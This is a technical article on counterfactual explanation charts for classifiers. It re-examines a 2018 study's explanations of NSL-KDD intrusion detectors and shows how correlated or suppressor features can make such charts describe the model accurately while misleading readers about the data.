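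In the credit example, CounterShapley assigns 53.3% to salary and 46.7% to age, which reverses the Greedy ranking. To see how this can happen, suppose the salary change alone gives a score of 0.30. The published percentages then imply that the age change alone gives 0.25. The two changes can be made in only two orders. Salary adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, an average of 0.40, which is 53.3% of the total increase of 0.75. Age adds 0.05 or 0.65, an average of 0.35. Most of the increase comes from combining the two changes. Greedy assigns all of that part to whichever change comes last, while CounterShapley divides it equally.

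Meulemeester and colleagues report a similar contrast for a loan application with four changes. Salary has the largest effect on the Greedy chart, but only because the changes to sex and city come before it. Its CounterShapley share is 23.2%, compared with 40.6% for sex. They also draw a "constellation" chart, which plots the score for every combination of changes, so readers can see whether some of them would have been enough without the rest.

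A feature's contribution can even be negative. In a model of wine quality, changing one feature lowered the target class's score on average, but the classification did not switch without that change. A deviation bar for this feature would not show this.

The two methods agree when the effects of the changes add up, as they do for a linear score. They can disagree on the probability computed from that score. If the three-feature detector uses the logistic function, Greedy attributes 64% of the fall in the probability of attack to count, compared with 76% of the fall in the score. A chart of contributions should therefore show whether it divides the fall in the score or in the probability.

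CounterShapley also needs the model's score for all 2ᴷ combinations of changes. This is practical when an explanation changes three or four features, but 30 changes would require more than a billion evaluations for each record, compared with 465 for Greedy.

Meulemeester and colleagues applied the charts to a bankrupt company that a model had wrongly labelled healthy. Correcting the prediction required lower asset growth, higher profit relative to sales and a higher net value per share. Asset growth accounted for more than half of the CounterShapley value. The increases in profit and net value are the opposite of what one would expect of a failing company. Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that the company's gains may have been speculative or that the model may have learned a spurious pattern, and the percentages fit either explanation.

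### Setting the changes against the data

A deviation is relative to the decision boundary, so a bar that means "low" does not show whether the value was low for normal traffic. Some tools provide this context by drawing the data behind the changes. *ViCE* (Gomez, Holter and colleagues, 2020) describes one for individual records. The tool gives each feature a column, shaded darker where more records lie, marks the record's own value, and draws arrows to the value it would need for a different prediction. Both values appear as numbers. The user can restrict the shading to records of one class, or lock a feature so that the search cannot change it.

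ViCE divides each feature's range into ten bins and repeatedly makes the one-bin move that changes the model's output most. By default it changes at most five features, by at most five bins each. Its arrows may not show the smallest change, and arrows may be missing only because the search reached its limits. Gomez and colleagues demonstrated the tool on one loan applicant but did not test it with users.

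Their successor tool, *AdViCE* (Gomez, Holter and colleagues, 2021), places two groups side by side, for example correct and mistaken approvals, and draws arrows between the bins of each feature's histogram. Hovering over an arrow highlights all the changes to one record, so the user can see which changes belong together. The developers again evaluated the tool through their own demonstration. When they examined rejected loan applicants, the search raised the number of recent credit inquiries beyond the values found even among applicants the model had accepted. They could not tell whether the model had learned a distorted pattern or the limits on the search were too loose.

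*DECE* (Cheng, Ming and Qu, 2020) summarises subgroups that the user defines by setting ranges, such as patients under 40 with low glucose. For each feature, it draws a histogram of the original values above a histogram of the modified ones. Bands between the histograms show how many records moved from each bin to every other, including moves that cancel out in the totals. Grey bars count the records for which the search found no valid change. Users can also narrow a subgroup step by step until it yields a decision rule.

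DECE's charts for a subgroup look like a feature-deviation plot, but each feature's column comes from a separate search in which that feature can take any value while the others must stay within the subgroup's ranges. The columns therefore do not combine into one modified input. Cheng and colleagues chose this design because changing many features at once overwhelmed users. In *AdViCE*, Gomez and colleagues object that summaries of one feature at a time miss the relationships between features.

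Cheng and colleagues illustrate the value of subgroups with an imagined developer who checks a credit model for bias. The changes found by the search included the recorded gender for only 22 of the 550 men, so an average over all the men would barely show this. The share was larger among men with good jobs and above-moderate savings who wanted to buy a car.

The only people outside the team who assessed DECE in the paper were three medical students, who used it for 20 minutes after a 30-minute introduction. Two found it easy to use, while the third at first misread the lines that represent individual records. One said that the histograms did not help her much and asked for medical reference ranges instead. Two worried about giving the tool to patients because patients' medical knowledge varies so much. The interviews gave the developers useful comments on the design but did not measure whether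 the students drew correct conclusions about the model.

In a larger study, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual measures of a good counterfactual match people's opinions. Each of the 167 participants rated 12 of 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on qualities such as understandability and plausibility. Participants saw the counterfactuals as tables with the changed features highlighted. The ratings correlated only weakly with seven standard measures, including the number of changed features and the distance from the original, and the correlations varied between datasets. Combining the measures did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings.

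With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, so it may have missed moderate ones. It also measured opinions rather than understanding. Still, it gives no reason to assume that readers will prefer a chart because it has fewer or shorter bars.

### A form of words

The wording matters because people tend to take statements about a model as claims about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about an AI system. Another learned that a system had predicted a low salary for him. A third also read counterfactual explanations, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if he had owned an office plant.

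People who read the explanations were more willing to recommend such actions than people in either of the other groups. But they did not rate the features as significantly better predictors of salary than people who saw only the prediction did. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations changed people's beliefs about causes. In a second experiment, a note that AI systems capture correlations, which need not be causal, weakened the effect.

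Even developers of these tools can use this kind of wording. Gomez and colleagues illustrate ViCE with a patient whom a model wrongly classified as diabetic. They write that, according to the model, the patient would need slightly higher blood pressure and skin thickness "to become healthy". But the patient's true label was already negative. The changes would have corrected the model's classification and are not medical advice.

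A safer reading names the classifier, the records, the target class and the distance, and keeps the changes together:

> For [these records], the nearest inputs that [this classifier] labels [target class], measured by [this distance] within [these bounds], have [higher or lower] values of [these features], by [these amounts].

An analyst might write the following (the numbers are invented): "For 200 normal connections that the neural network flagged as denial of service, the nearest inputs that it labels normal last 50 seconds longer on average and have lower counts. We measured distance by squared standardised changes with equal weights and searched only within the range of the training data. Duration rose in 196 of the 200 records. These changes to the network's inputs do not show what causes attacks."

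A shorter description, such as "the model finds zero duration suspicious", sounds like a rule for all zero-second connections. But the chart covers only those the detector got wrong, and the detector may have passed thousands of others. The shorter description also leaves out the lower counts and the distance, which a reader needs to judge the duration bar.

If a caption has no room for the full statement, a shorter version is "nearest inputs labelled normal: longer duration, lower count", which makes no claim about what the model treats as suspicious. A note below the chart can give the classifier, the records and the distance.

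## What the plots showed about intrusion detectors trained on NSL-KDD

Marino and colleagues drew their charts for two detectors trained on NSL-KDD, a reduced version of the 1999 contest data. They listed nine reasons for false alarms, including short duration, and considered the explanation satisfactory because it matched what a security expert would expect. Their published figures and other descriptions of the data are enough to check parts of this explanation.

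### The data and the two detectors

In *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (2009), Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues reported two faults in the contest data that led to very poor evaluations of intrusion detectors. They proposed replacing it with NSL-KDD, a selection of the contest records that leaves out redundant and duplicate ones. The NSL-KDD training file has 125,973 records, compared with the 4,898,431 that TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists for the contest.

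The selection also changed the mix of records. According to FKIE-CAD, a German research group that catalogues intrusion datasets, each record has a difficulty score, and the selection took fewer records from difficulty levels that were more common in the contest data. How often a value appears in NSL-KDD is therefore a poor guide to how often it appears on the network.

Selecting records cannot remove faults in the staged traffic itself. FKIE-CAD's *kdd cup 1999*, the catalogue's entry on the contest data, reports that the time-to-live value, a counter that limits how many routers may forward a packet, was often enough to identify attacks in the original traffic. The contest features do not include this counter, but they may contain other traces of the staging. If a detector had learned such a trace, its chart could look just as convincing.

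NSL-KDD sorts attacks into four categories. Marino and colleagues kept denial of service and probing, and left out the other two, in which an outsider breaks into a machine or a user gains administrator rights. According to the description of the contest data on OpenML, a site that hosts datasets, these last two kinds are hidden in packet contents and normally involve a single connection. Denial of service and probing involve many connections in a short time, so they are easier to see in connection records.

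*Towards an Efficient Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection for Software-Defined Networks* (2018) gives the size of each class. The training file has 67,343 normal, 45,927 denial-of-service and 11,656 probing records, which add up to the 124,926 that Marino and colleagues report. The test file has 19,590 records in these classes, but Marino and colleagues report 16,557 and do not explain the difference. They may have dropped attack types that do not occur in the training data, which would have made the test easier.

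The linear classifier labelled 95.7% of the training records and 93.6% of the test records correctly. The neural network, a multilayer perceptron, achieved 99.5% and 95.5%. Normal connections make up 54% of the training data, but Marino and colleagues trained both models on small batches with equal numbers from each class. Balancing the batches moves the decision boundary towards the normal records, which tends to cause more false alarms and fewer missed attacks. The shift also affects the bars, because the search measures every change up to that boundary.

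The accuracies imply that the linear classifier misclassified about 1,060 test records and the network 745, counting every type of confusion among the three classes. Marino and colleagues do not report how many records each chart averages, or whether those records come from the training or the test data.

### The reasons read from the bars

The two models' charts looked similar for normal connections that a detector had mislabelled as denial of service. Marino and colleagues listed the following features, where "high" and "low" are relative to the modified inputs.

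| Feature | What it measures | Value in the false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| count | Recent connections to the same host | High |
| dst_host_count | Connections to the same destination address | High |
| dst_host_same_src_port_rate | Share of connections from the same source port | High |
| duration | Length of the connection in seconds | Low |
| num_root | Operations performed as root, the administrator account | Low |
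| logged_in | Whether somebody logged in successfully | Low |
| is_guest_login | Whether the login was a guest's | Low |
| diff_srv_rate | Share of connections to different services | Low |
| dst_host_srv_count | Connections to the same destination port | Low |

The entries for root operations and guest logins could hardly have been anything but "low". Neither appears in any of the 100 records previewed in Hugging Face's *NSL KDD*, an online copy of the dataset. If a false alarm starts at zero on these features, the search can only raise them.

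It is also odd that root operations make a connection look harmless. The choice of classes may explain this. Marino and colleagues left out the categories that contain most of the attacks in which an intruder works as root, so root operations in the remaining records would mostly come from legitimate administrators. A detector trained on all four categories might respond to root operations quite differently.

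For denial-of-service attacks that the detectors had labelled normal, Marino and colleagues say the charts show lower error rates and more successful logins. Both are usual in normal traffic, so they accept this explanation too. With only two classes and no bounds, the linear classifier's chart for missed attacks would have been its false-alarm chart turned upside down. Logins appear in both lists with opposite signs, but error rates are missing from the list for false alarms, possibly because an error rate that is already zero cannot go lower.

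The chart that included categories covered only the neural network's false alarms. For these connections, the search changed the service but not the protocol. Most of them had used a service recorded as "private", so Marino and colleagues concluded that the model treats "private" as suspicious. They took the unchanged protocol as a sign that it was irrelevant to the mistakes.

The way they encoded categories as numbers could have produced the same contrast. They do not describe the encoding, but their use of rounding suggests one whole number per category. Hugging Face's copy of NSL-KDD has 70 services and three protocols. If the codes run from 0 to 69 and from 0 to 2, with records spread evenly over them, moving half a step, which is enough to round to the next code, changes the service by about 0.02 standard deviations and the protocol by about 0.61. With equal distance weights, the search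 would change the service much more readily even if the detector depended equally on both.

Marino and colleagues' t-SNE map cannot help to choose between such explanations, because its two axes do not correspond to any feature.

### The zero-duration inference

Marino and colleagues based their claim about zero duration on their finding that every false alarm lasted zero seconds. But the strength of this evidence depends on what share of other connections also lasted zero seconds. They do not report this base rate for NSL-KDD as a whole or for the normal connections that the detectors classified correctly.

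The contest data provide a rough substitute. Codementor's *Spark & Python*, a programming tutorial, computes statistics for a 10% extract with 494,021 records. Duration is zero in 97.5% of these records and in 88% of the normal ones. In Hugging Face's preview of NSL-KDD, duration is zero for 40 of the 48 normal connections.

A duration of zero is common partly because the data record duration in whole seconds, so even an ordinary visit to a web page can have a duration of zero. All 26 normal web connections in the preview do, including one that returned 13,788 bytes.

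In the dataset, 88% of normal connections have zero duration. If the false alarms were a random sample of these normal connections, ten of them would all have zero duration 28% of the time, but fifty would only 0.2% of the time. If the chart was based on hundreds of false alarms, zero duration was almost certainly more common among them than among normal connections in general. Even then, the detector might be responding to something correlated with short duration, such as a high count.

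The claim also has to be consistent with the connections that the detectors classified as normal. If 88% of the normal training records have zero duration, there are about 59,000 such records. The neural network made about 625 mistakes of all kinds on the training data. Even if all of them were false alarms on zero-duration connections, the network classified about 99% of the normal zero-duration connections correctly. The linear classifier made about 5,400 training mistakes, so it classified at least 91% of them correctly. The network's result hardly depends on the borrowed 88% figure. If only half of the normal training records had zero duration, the network would still have classified 98% of that half correctly.

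So zero duration alone did not make these detectors raise an alarm. Comparing how common each value is in the two classes gives a better reading. The extract has 391,458 denial-of-service records of six types, five of which always have zero duration. The sixth, "back", has 2,203 records whose durations add up to 284 seconds, so at most 284 of those records can have a duration above zero.

Zero duration is therefore only about 1.14 times as common in denial-of service traffic as in normal traffic, but a duration above zero is at least 165 times as common in normal traffic. NSL-KDD has a different mix of records, so its ratios will differ, but the asymmetry is large enough that a detector could easily learn to treat a longer duration as evidence against denial of service and give zero duration almost no weight.

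This fits the search's behavior, since it lengthened connections until the detector classified them as normal. The search penalized longer durations, so it would not have used them unless they helped change the classification. If the search worked properly, it is reasonable to conclude that a longer duration lowers the denial-of-service score relative to the normal score for these false alarms. However, the accuracy figures contradict a general rule that zero duration is suspicious.

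### Agreement with expert expectation

Marino and colleagues judged their explanations by whether they matched expert knowledge. They called the explanation for the false alarms satisfactory because an expert would expect a denial-of-service attack to show many connections, short durations and few logins. But a chart of the data alone could also pass this test. The following table counts the records in Hugging Face's preview without using any classifier. It groups all kinds of attack together because the preview does not separate them.

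| Property of the connection | Normal (48 records) | Attack (52 records) |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of zero | 40 (83%) | 52 (100%) |
| Successful login | 32 (67%) | 2 (4%) |
| Count above 100 | 5 (10%) | 35 (67%) |
| Service "private" | 1 (2%) | 23 (44%) |
| diff_srv_rate above zero | 5 (10%) | 43 (83%) |

The first four rows contain the reasons that Marino and colleagues highlighted: short duration, few logins, many connections and the "private" service. An expert would recognise an attack here too, though the rows contain no information about what any detector learned. *Learning to Detect* (2021) makes a similar comparison, plotting the NSL-KDD training data separately for each type of attack. The plots show that denial of service is associated with many connections and a high rate of attempts that got no reply. The paper gives the usual explanation that a server busy with an attacker's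 connections cannot handle legitimate requests.

According to OpenML's description, Stolfo and colleagues used domain knowledge to add some of the features, such as the number of failed logins. So an expert who finds a chart of these features sensible may partly be recognising their designers' ideas.

The last row of the table contradicts the charts. Marino and colleagues list a low diff_srv_rate among the reasons for false alarms and cite it as an example of knowledge that can be extracted from the model. In the preview, however, a rate of zero is typical of normal connections and unusual for attacks. The preview is not a random sample, and the pattern may be different for denial of service in the full dataset. If the pattern holds there, this bar is more informative than the others, because comparing the classes would have suggested the opposite sign. But we can't tell from an expert's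 approval whether the bar reflects how the detector works or comes from the search settings.

If Marino and colleagues had plotted the class differences in the data beside the deviations, readers could have seen which bars showed anything beyond those differences. They report only one linear classifier and one neural network, without repeated training, so readers can't tell whether a second network with the same design would produce the same bars. The resemblance between the two models' charts is some evidence that the result is stable. However, both models learned from the same data and both searches used the same measure of distance, so the charts could look alike even if the models learned different rules.

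### A contrastive explanation in which duration pointed the other way

Mane and Rao (2021), in *Explaining Network Intrusion Detection System Using Explainable AI Framework*, trained a larger neural network, with hidden layers of 1,024, 768 and 512 units, on NSL-KDD. It classified traffic as normal or attack, with all four attack categories combined into one class. Its accuracy on the full test file was 82.4%.

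One method they used to explain it was the contrastive explanation method, from an IBM toolkit. It looks for a "pertinent positive", a minimal set of features that is enough to keep the original classification, and a "pertinent negative", something that must be absent from the record for the classification to hold. A pertinent negative is close to what a feature-deviation plot shows, because adding the absent features changes the class.

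Mane and Rao give one example of a pertinent negative. The network had classified a connection as normal with a probability of almost 1. The method raised three features, and the probability of attack went from practically zero to 0.82:

| Feature | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| duration | 0.000035 | 0.02 |
| hot (a count of signs of sensitive activity) | 0 | 0.12 |
| dst_host_serror_rate (an error rate for the destination host) | 0 | 0.03 |

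Here a longer duration helped turn a normal connection into a supposed attack, the opposite of its effect in Marino and colleagues' charts.

The increase in duration was larger than it looks, because Mane and Rao scaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 and a few connections last many hours. The longest in Hugging Face's copy lasts about 42,900 seconds, which would make 0.02 about 14 minutes. But the original duration would then be 1.5 seconds, which does not fit data recorded in whole seconds. An original duration of two seconds would fit a maximum of about 57,700 seconds, which would make 0.02 about 19 minutes. Either value is more than one standard deviation (708 seconds) in the contest extract. Because of the scaling, a large change in duration counted as a small one in the search.

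The method may have fixed the direction of the changes in advance. A search for what is absent from a record adds things to it, and all three features did increase. If the method permits only increases, we can't infer anything about what the network learned from their direction. For duration, this matters little in practice, because a connection that lasted about two seconds could hardly become shorter. Marino and colleagues' false alarms could not have become shorter either. In both studies, we learn more from which class the longer duration favoured.

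Both results can be correct, because "attack" covered different things in each. In the contest extract, normal connections last 217 seconds on average. Denial-of-service connections last almost no time, but port sweeps, a kind of probing, average 1,915 seconds. Connections from the "warezclient" attack, which is in a category Marino and colleagues left out, average 615 seconds. A long duration is therefore evidence against denial of service but can be evidence for some other attacks. Marino and colleagues' detectors were also trained on port sweeps, but their charts covered only confusions between normal traffic and denial of service.

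The example from Mane and Rao is weaker evidence than an average over many records. It concerns one connection, and the three changes occurred together, so the longer duration might have had little effect without the other two. The example is still evidence against assuming that any detector trained on NSL-KDD will learn to treat short connections as suspicious, though it doesn't refute the 2018 result for the 2018 detectors.

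Mane and Rao's SHAP results give further reason for caution. SHAP divides a prediction among the features, and they used it to summarise the network's behaviour over many records. According to their caption, a high dst_host_serror_rate lowers the probability of attack, but the contrastive method raised the same feature to get the classification "attack". Both findings can hold because a neural network can respond differently to different records, but they do not discuss the contrast.

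They also used an algorithm that learns simple rules from the data. It produced five rules, one of which labels a connection an attack if it contains a wrong fragment (a faulty piece of a packet). The rules classified 98.2% of the training records and 79.5% of the test records correctly, and none of them used duration. The movement of duration in the 2018 charts is more interesting because a detector can do well on the NSL-KDD training data without using it.

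### Later accounts of the 2018 result

In their survey *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)*, Neupane, Ables and colleagues (2022) call the 2018 paper "impactful" and consider its method a good way to explain why a classification occurred. They list as a limitation that Marino and colleagues tested the method only on denial-of-service attacks from NSL-KDD. The published charts do cover only those attacks, although the detectors also had a probing class.

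The survey is less accurate about the evidence. It says the t-SNE map shows which features caused the mistakes and how strongly, but only the bar charts do that. It also describes the goal as explaining attacks designed to confuse a model, but the misclassified records were ordinary entries in the dataset. Finally, it reports that Marino and colleagues developed strategies to overcome their model's weak points, but they left it to future research to use the explanations to improve accuracy.

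*When Explanations Help Attackers* (Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2018 method more carefully, as using minimal changes to correct misclassified records and highlight the most influential features. Its table of related work marks the method as lacking a test of whether its findings generalise. The paper does not discuss the zero-duration claim.

Neither paper repeats the experiment. Mane and Rao came closer, since they used the same dataset and cited the 2018 paper, but their methods were different. They also did not mention that a longer duration had the opposite effect in their example.

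## How correlated features make a plot true of the model and misleading about the data

The 2018 charts conflict with the preview of NSL-KDD records on whether a high rate of connections to different services points to an attack. Either a fault in the search or correlated features could explain this. When features are correlated, an accurate classifier can use a feature that has nothing to do with the class, or respond to a feature in the opposite direction from the difference between the classes. A plot can then describe the classifier correctly and still give a false picture of the traffic.

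### A feature that only cancels noise

An invented detector has two features. The first, x1, is the number of connections a host has received in the last two seconds, and x2 is the number it usually receives at that time of day. Let z be the class, +1 for an attack and −1 for normal traffic, and let η be the usual load, which has nothing to do with attacks. On a suitable scale, with zero as the average load,

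x1 = z + η and x2 = η

The best classifier subtracts the usual load, x2, from the current load, x1. Its coefficients are w = (1, −1), so its score is x1 − x2 = z, which is always right. On its own, x2 is useless for detecting attacks, because they are equally common on busy and quiet hosts. It helps only by removing noise from x1. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

A normal connection with η = 0.4 has the original input (−0.6, 0.4) and a score of −1. This detector makes no mistakes, so the analyst has to explain a correct classification and sets "attack" as the target class. With equal distance weights, the linear formula gives a smallest change of (+0.5, −0.5), which moves the input to (−0.1, −0.1), where the score is zero.

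The chart has two bars of equal length, negative for x1 and positive for x2. A reader would conclude that the detector passed this connection because the host had received few connections and because it is usually busy. This describes the detector fairly, but it falsely suggests that busy hosts are safer. Plotting more records would not expose the problem, since every normal connection has a score of −1 and therefore the same two bars, whatever the load on its host.

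### Multiplying by the covariance

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues discussed this problem for brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a brain function originates, but a large coefficient may belong to a measurement that only helps to cancel noise.

Their remedy is to multiply the coefficients by the covariance matrix of the features, which records how much each pair of features varies together. If the two classes are equally common and η has variance v, the two entries of the product are:

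- for x1: (1 + v) · 1 + v · (−1) = 1
- for x2: v · 1 + v · (−1) = 0

The result is (1, 0) for any v, so the second bar disappears. Each entry is the covariance between one feature and the detector's score. The second entry is zero because, across real records, the score does not rise or fall with the usual load.

The search can produce the same result. In the linear formula, the change is proportional to Q⁻¹w. If the analyst sets Q to the inverse of the covariance matrix, the smallest change becomes (+1, 0), which moves the record to (0.4, 0.4). x2 no longer has a bar, although the detector and the original record are the same.

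### When the noise is only partly shared

A real suppressor is seldom an exact copy of the noise in another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a more general case (XAI stands for explainable AI). In their model, x1 is the class plus noise with standard deviation s1, and x2 is pure noise with standard deviation s2. Both noise terms follow a normal distribution, and their correlation is c. The classifier with the fewest possible errors is then linear, and its coefficients are in the proportion

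w1 : w2 = 1 : −r, where r = c · s1 / s2

It uses x2 whenever c is not zero. For a record (x1, x2), the linear formula gives the smallest change to the boundary:

δ = −(x1 − r · x2) / (1 + r²) · (1, −r)

The suppressor's bar is therefore |r| times as long as the other one for every record that is not on the boundary. (The paper's formula for the modified input has a misprint, and the point it gives is generally not on the boundary.) In the case that Wilming and colleagues illustrate, c is 0.8, s1² is 0.8 and s2² is 0.5. This makes r about 1.01, so the feature that is unrelated to the class has the slightly longer bar. Ignoring that feature would lower a classifier's best possible accuracy from about 97% to 87%.

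In another of their examples, the suppressor's coefficient is about twice as large as the informative feature's. But these ratios depend on the units, and Wilming and colleagues did not standardise the features. Standardising reduces the ratio from 1.01 to 0.53 in the illustrated case and from about 2.07 to 0.57 in the other. In this two-feature model, the suppressor always has the shorter bar after standardising, but the bar disappears only if c is zero.

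With more features, the suppressor can have the longest bar even after standardising. Suppose ten features each contain the class signal, a shared noise term and some noise of their own, where each of these three components has a variance of 1, and an eleventh feature contains only the shared noise. The best classifier averages the ten and subtracts the eleventh. Because the class signal is spread over ten features while the eleventh alone cancels the shared noise, the suppressor's bar is almost six times as long as any other. Connection records contain groups of related counts and rates, so a real detector could have a similar arrangement.

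Correlation can also reverse the sign of a bar. Suppose that in the illustrated case x2 contains a little of the class signal, averaging +0.3 in attacks and −0.3 in normal traffic. The best coefficients are then in the ratio 1 to −0.76. High values of x2 are more common in attacks, but the classifier still treats them as evidence against an attack, because x2 is more useful for cancelling noise than for its own signal. The coefficient of x2 would stay negative until the class averages reached about ±0.63.

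This could be why the 2018 charts and the preview disagree about the rate of connections to different services. A high rate may be more common in attacks, while a detector that already has the other counts and rates may use it mainly to correct them. Testing this would require the coefficients of the 2018 linear classifier and the correlations between the features.

### Which methods give the suppressor no importance

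Wilming and colleagues worked out what a range of explanation methods return for their two-feature model. They checked the results against the minimal requirement that a method should assign importance to a feature only if that feature is statistically associated with the class.

| Method | What it measures | Importance of the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance pattern (the 2014 remedy) | How a feature varies with the model's output | Zero |
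| M-plot | The average output among records with a given value of the feature | Zero |
| FIRM | How much that average varies | Zero |
| Shapley values of R² | Each feature's share of the explained variance | Zero |
| Coefficients or gradients | How fast the output changes with the feature | Not zero |
| Partial dependence plot | The average output when the analyst sets the feature and leaves the rest | Not zero |
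| Permutation importance | The loss of accuracy after shuffling the feature | Not zero |
| SHAP | Each feature's share of one prediction | Not zero |
| LIME | The coefficients of a simple model fitted around one record | Not zero |
| Counterfactual explanation | The smallest change that alters the classification | Not zero |

The methods that return zero all use the statistics of the training data, including correlations between features. For example, records whose x2 is higher by 1 have an x1 that is higher by r on average. The higher x1 raises the score as much as the higher x2 lowers it, so the M-plot for x2 is flat. A partial dependence plot is not flat because the analyst changes x2 without changing x1. The search for the smallest change also allows each feature to change separately.

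Using real data does not by itself stop a method from crediting the suppressor. Permutation importance still credits it, because shuffling x2 destroys the correlation that made x2 useful. The suppressor's Shapley value for R² is zero only if the analyst computes it from the one fitted model. Training a separate model for each subset of features gives the suppressor a share of R².

An earlier benchmark supports this. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated 100 datasets of 1,000 64-pixel images. They put the class signal in the left half of each image and a strong source of noise in both upper corners. Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, their coefficients gave considerable weight to the upper right corner, which was unrelated to the class. SHAP, LIME and permutation importance did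 the same. The benchmark did not include counterfactuals, but with equal distance weights, the deviation bars would have followed the coefficients and marked the same corner.

It is unclear how often this happens outside constructed examples. Wilming, Budding and colleagues write that the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. They recommend simulations with realistic data from the relevant field.

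### Whether the bar is wrong

A defender of the plot can reply that the detector does use x2, so the bar is correct. Lowering x2 from 0.4 to −0.6 in the connection record, with x1 unchanged, raises the score from −1 to 0. If the system that supplies the usual load breaks down, or an intruder tampers with it, the detector will make mistakes, and its operator would get no warning from a chart without a bar for x2. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that knowing which features influence a model can help with debugging, but consider it insufficient without knowledge of the training data.

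In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In their simplest example, which is much like the invented detector, the model combines two features so that the noise cancels completely, which makes its output statistically independent of the suppressor. They argue that intervening on the suppressor would not affect the output.

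The two positions are compatible because they concern different changes. If the usual load on a host actually rises by 1, the current number of connections also rises by 1, and the score stays the same. If somebody edits only x2 in the record, the score falls by 1. The smallest-change search makes this kind of edit, so its bars are reliable for edited records but not for predicting what would happen on the network.

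In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the frequency of a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will then use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees a bar for age may think that age is a risk factor, or may know that it is not and reject a sound model. Similarly, a hiring model's bar for a protected attribute such as sex looks the same whether the model is using a link between sex and work performance or removing irrelevant differences between the sexes from another feature.

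The requirement that an important feature be associated with the class by itself is also open to dispute. Suppose that η in the invented detector has a variance of 1. If an analyst knows only that x1 is −0.6, the chance of an attack is 23%. Once the analyst learns that x2 is 0.4, the chance drops to zero. So x2 carries information about the class, but only in combination with x1. Wilming, Budding and colleagues are aware of such conditional dependence and argue that it should be interpreted differently from a direct association. They suggest keeping only the features that both influence the model and are associated with the class. For a deviation plot, it seems better to keep every bar and mark the features that do not differ between the classes, because deleting their bars would hide how the detector works.

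### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have had much the same argument about Shapley values. To divide a prediction among the features, one needs to know what the model would output if only some of the features were known, and there are two common ways to fill in the rest. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare them:

- Interventional Shapley values fill in the unknown features with values from the data, without regard to the known ones. This breaks the correlations between them.
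- Observational Shapley values use the values that the unknown features tend to have, given the known ones. This keeps the correlations.

For a linear model, the interventional value of feature i is

φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ its average. Observational values also depend on the correlations. Chen and colleagues use the model f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 and the record (1, 1, 1), with averages of zero. The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 are strongly correlated, their observational values move towards 2.5 each, because knowing one of them almost reveals the other.

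Observational values can give credit to a feature the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on US health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional value of zero but a nonzero observational value, because it is correlated with features the model does use. The observational result is wrong as a description of the model's arithmetic, but it can reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers deliberately left out. Chen and colleagues note that a simple analysis of correlations could also find this.

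They then tried both versions on two tasks. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers on a lending website would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced as many as ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because setting a feature to its average changes a linear score by exactly its interventional Shapley value. The experiment measured only the model's prediction, so it isn't evidence that applicants who made these changes would repay more often.

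The second task was to find genes that influence the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to use a few features from each correlated group and give the rest zero weight. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it also ranked highly some genes that the model didn't use but that were correlated with ones it did. But they got a similar improvement by keeping interventional values and training an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features. This took seconds, compared with six hours for the observational calculation.

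Chen and colleagues conclude that the right version depends on the purpose. Someone who was refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model, whereas a biologist wants to know about the genes and has little interest in the particular model.

An unconstrained deviation plot is on the model's side. The search changes features without regard to their correlations and consults only the classifier. If the classifier ignores a feature, changing it adds to the distance without helping to alter the classification, so the feature gets no bar. This is true of neural networks as well as linear models, provided that Q is diagonal and the search finds the smallest change. The mortality model's chart would therefore have no bar for body mass index. If the analyst set Q to the inverse of the covariance matrix instead, body mass index would get a bar, because it varies with the model's output. The same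 setting that removes a suppressor's bar can create one for a feature the model doesn't use. (A search restricted to realistic records also brings in the data.)

Observational Shapley values do not solve the suppressor problem. For the connection at (−0.6, 0.4), again with a variance of 1 for η, the average score is 0 when nothing is known, −0.54 when only x1 is known, 0 when only x2 is known, and −1 when both are. The usual load, x2, therefore contributes 0 if it comes first and −0.46 if it comes second, which averages to −0.23, compared with an interventional value of −0.40. An explanation that is true to the data in Chen and colleagues' sense accounts for correlations, but it can still give credit to a feature that is not associated with the class by itself.

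### A bar for an average value

Even when the features are independent, a bar doesn't necessarily mean that the record's value was unusual. The table compares two connections, A and B, that both score 2.6 on the three-feature detector with coefficients (2, −1, 0.5) for count, duration and error rate. The features are standardised, so zero is the average.

| | Count | Duration | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
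| A: original value | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A: interventional Shapley value | 2.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A: deviation | +0.99 | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| B: original value | 0.3 | 0 | 4.0 |
| B: interventional Shapley value | 0.6 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B: deviation | +0.99 | −0.50 | +0.25 |

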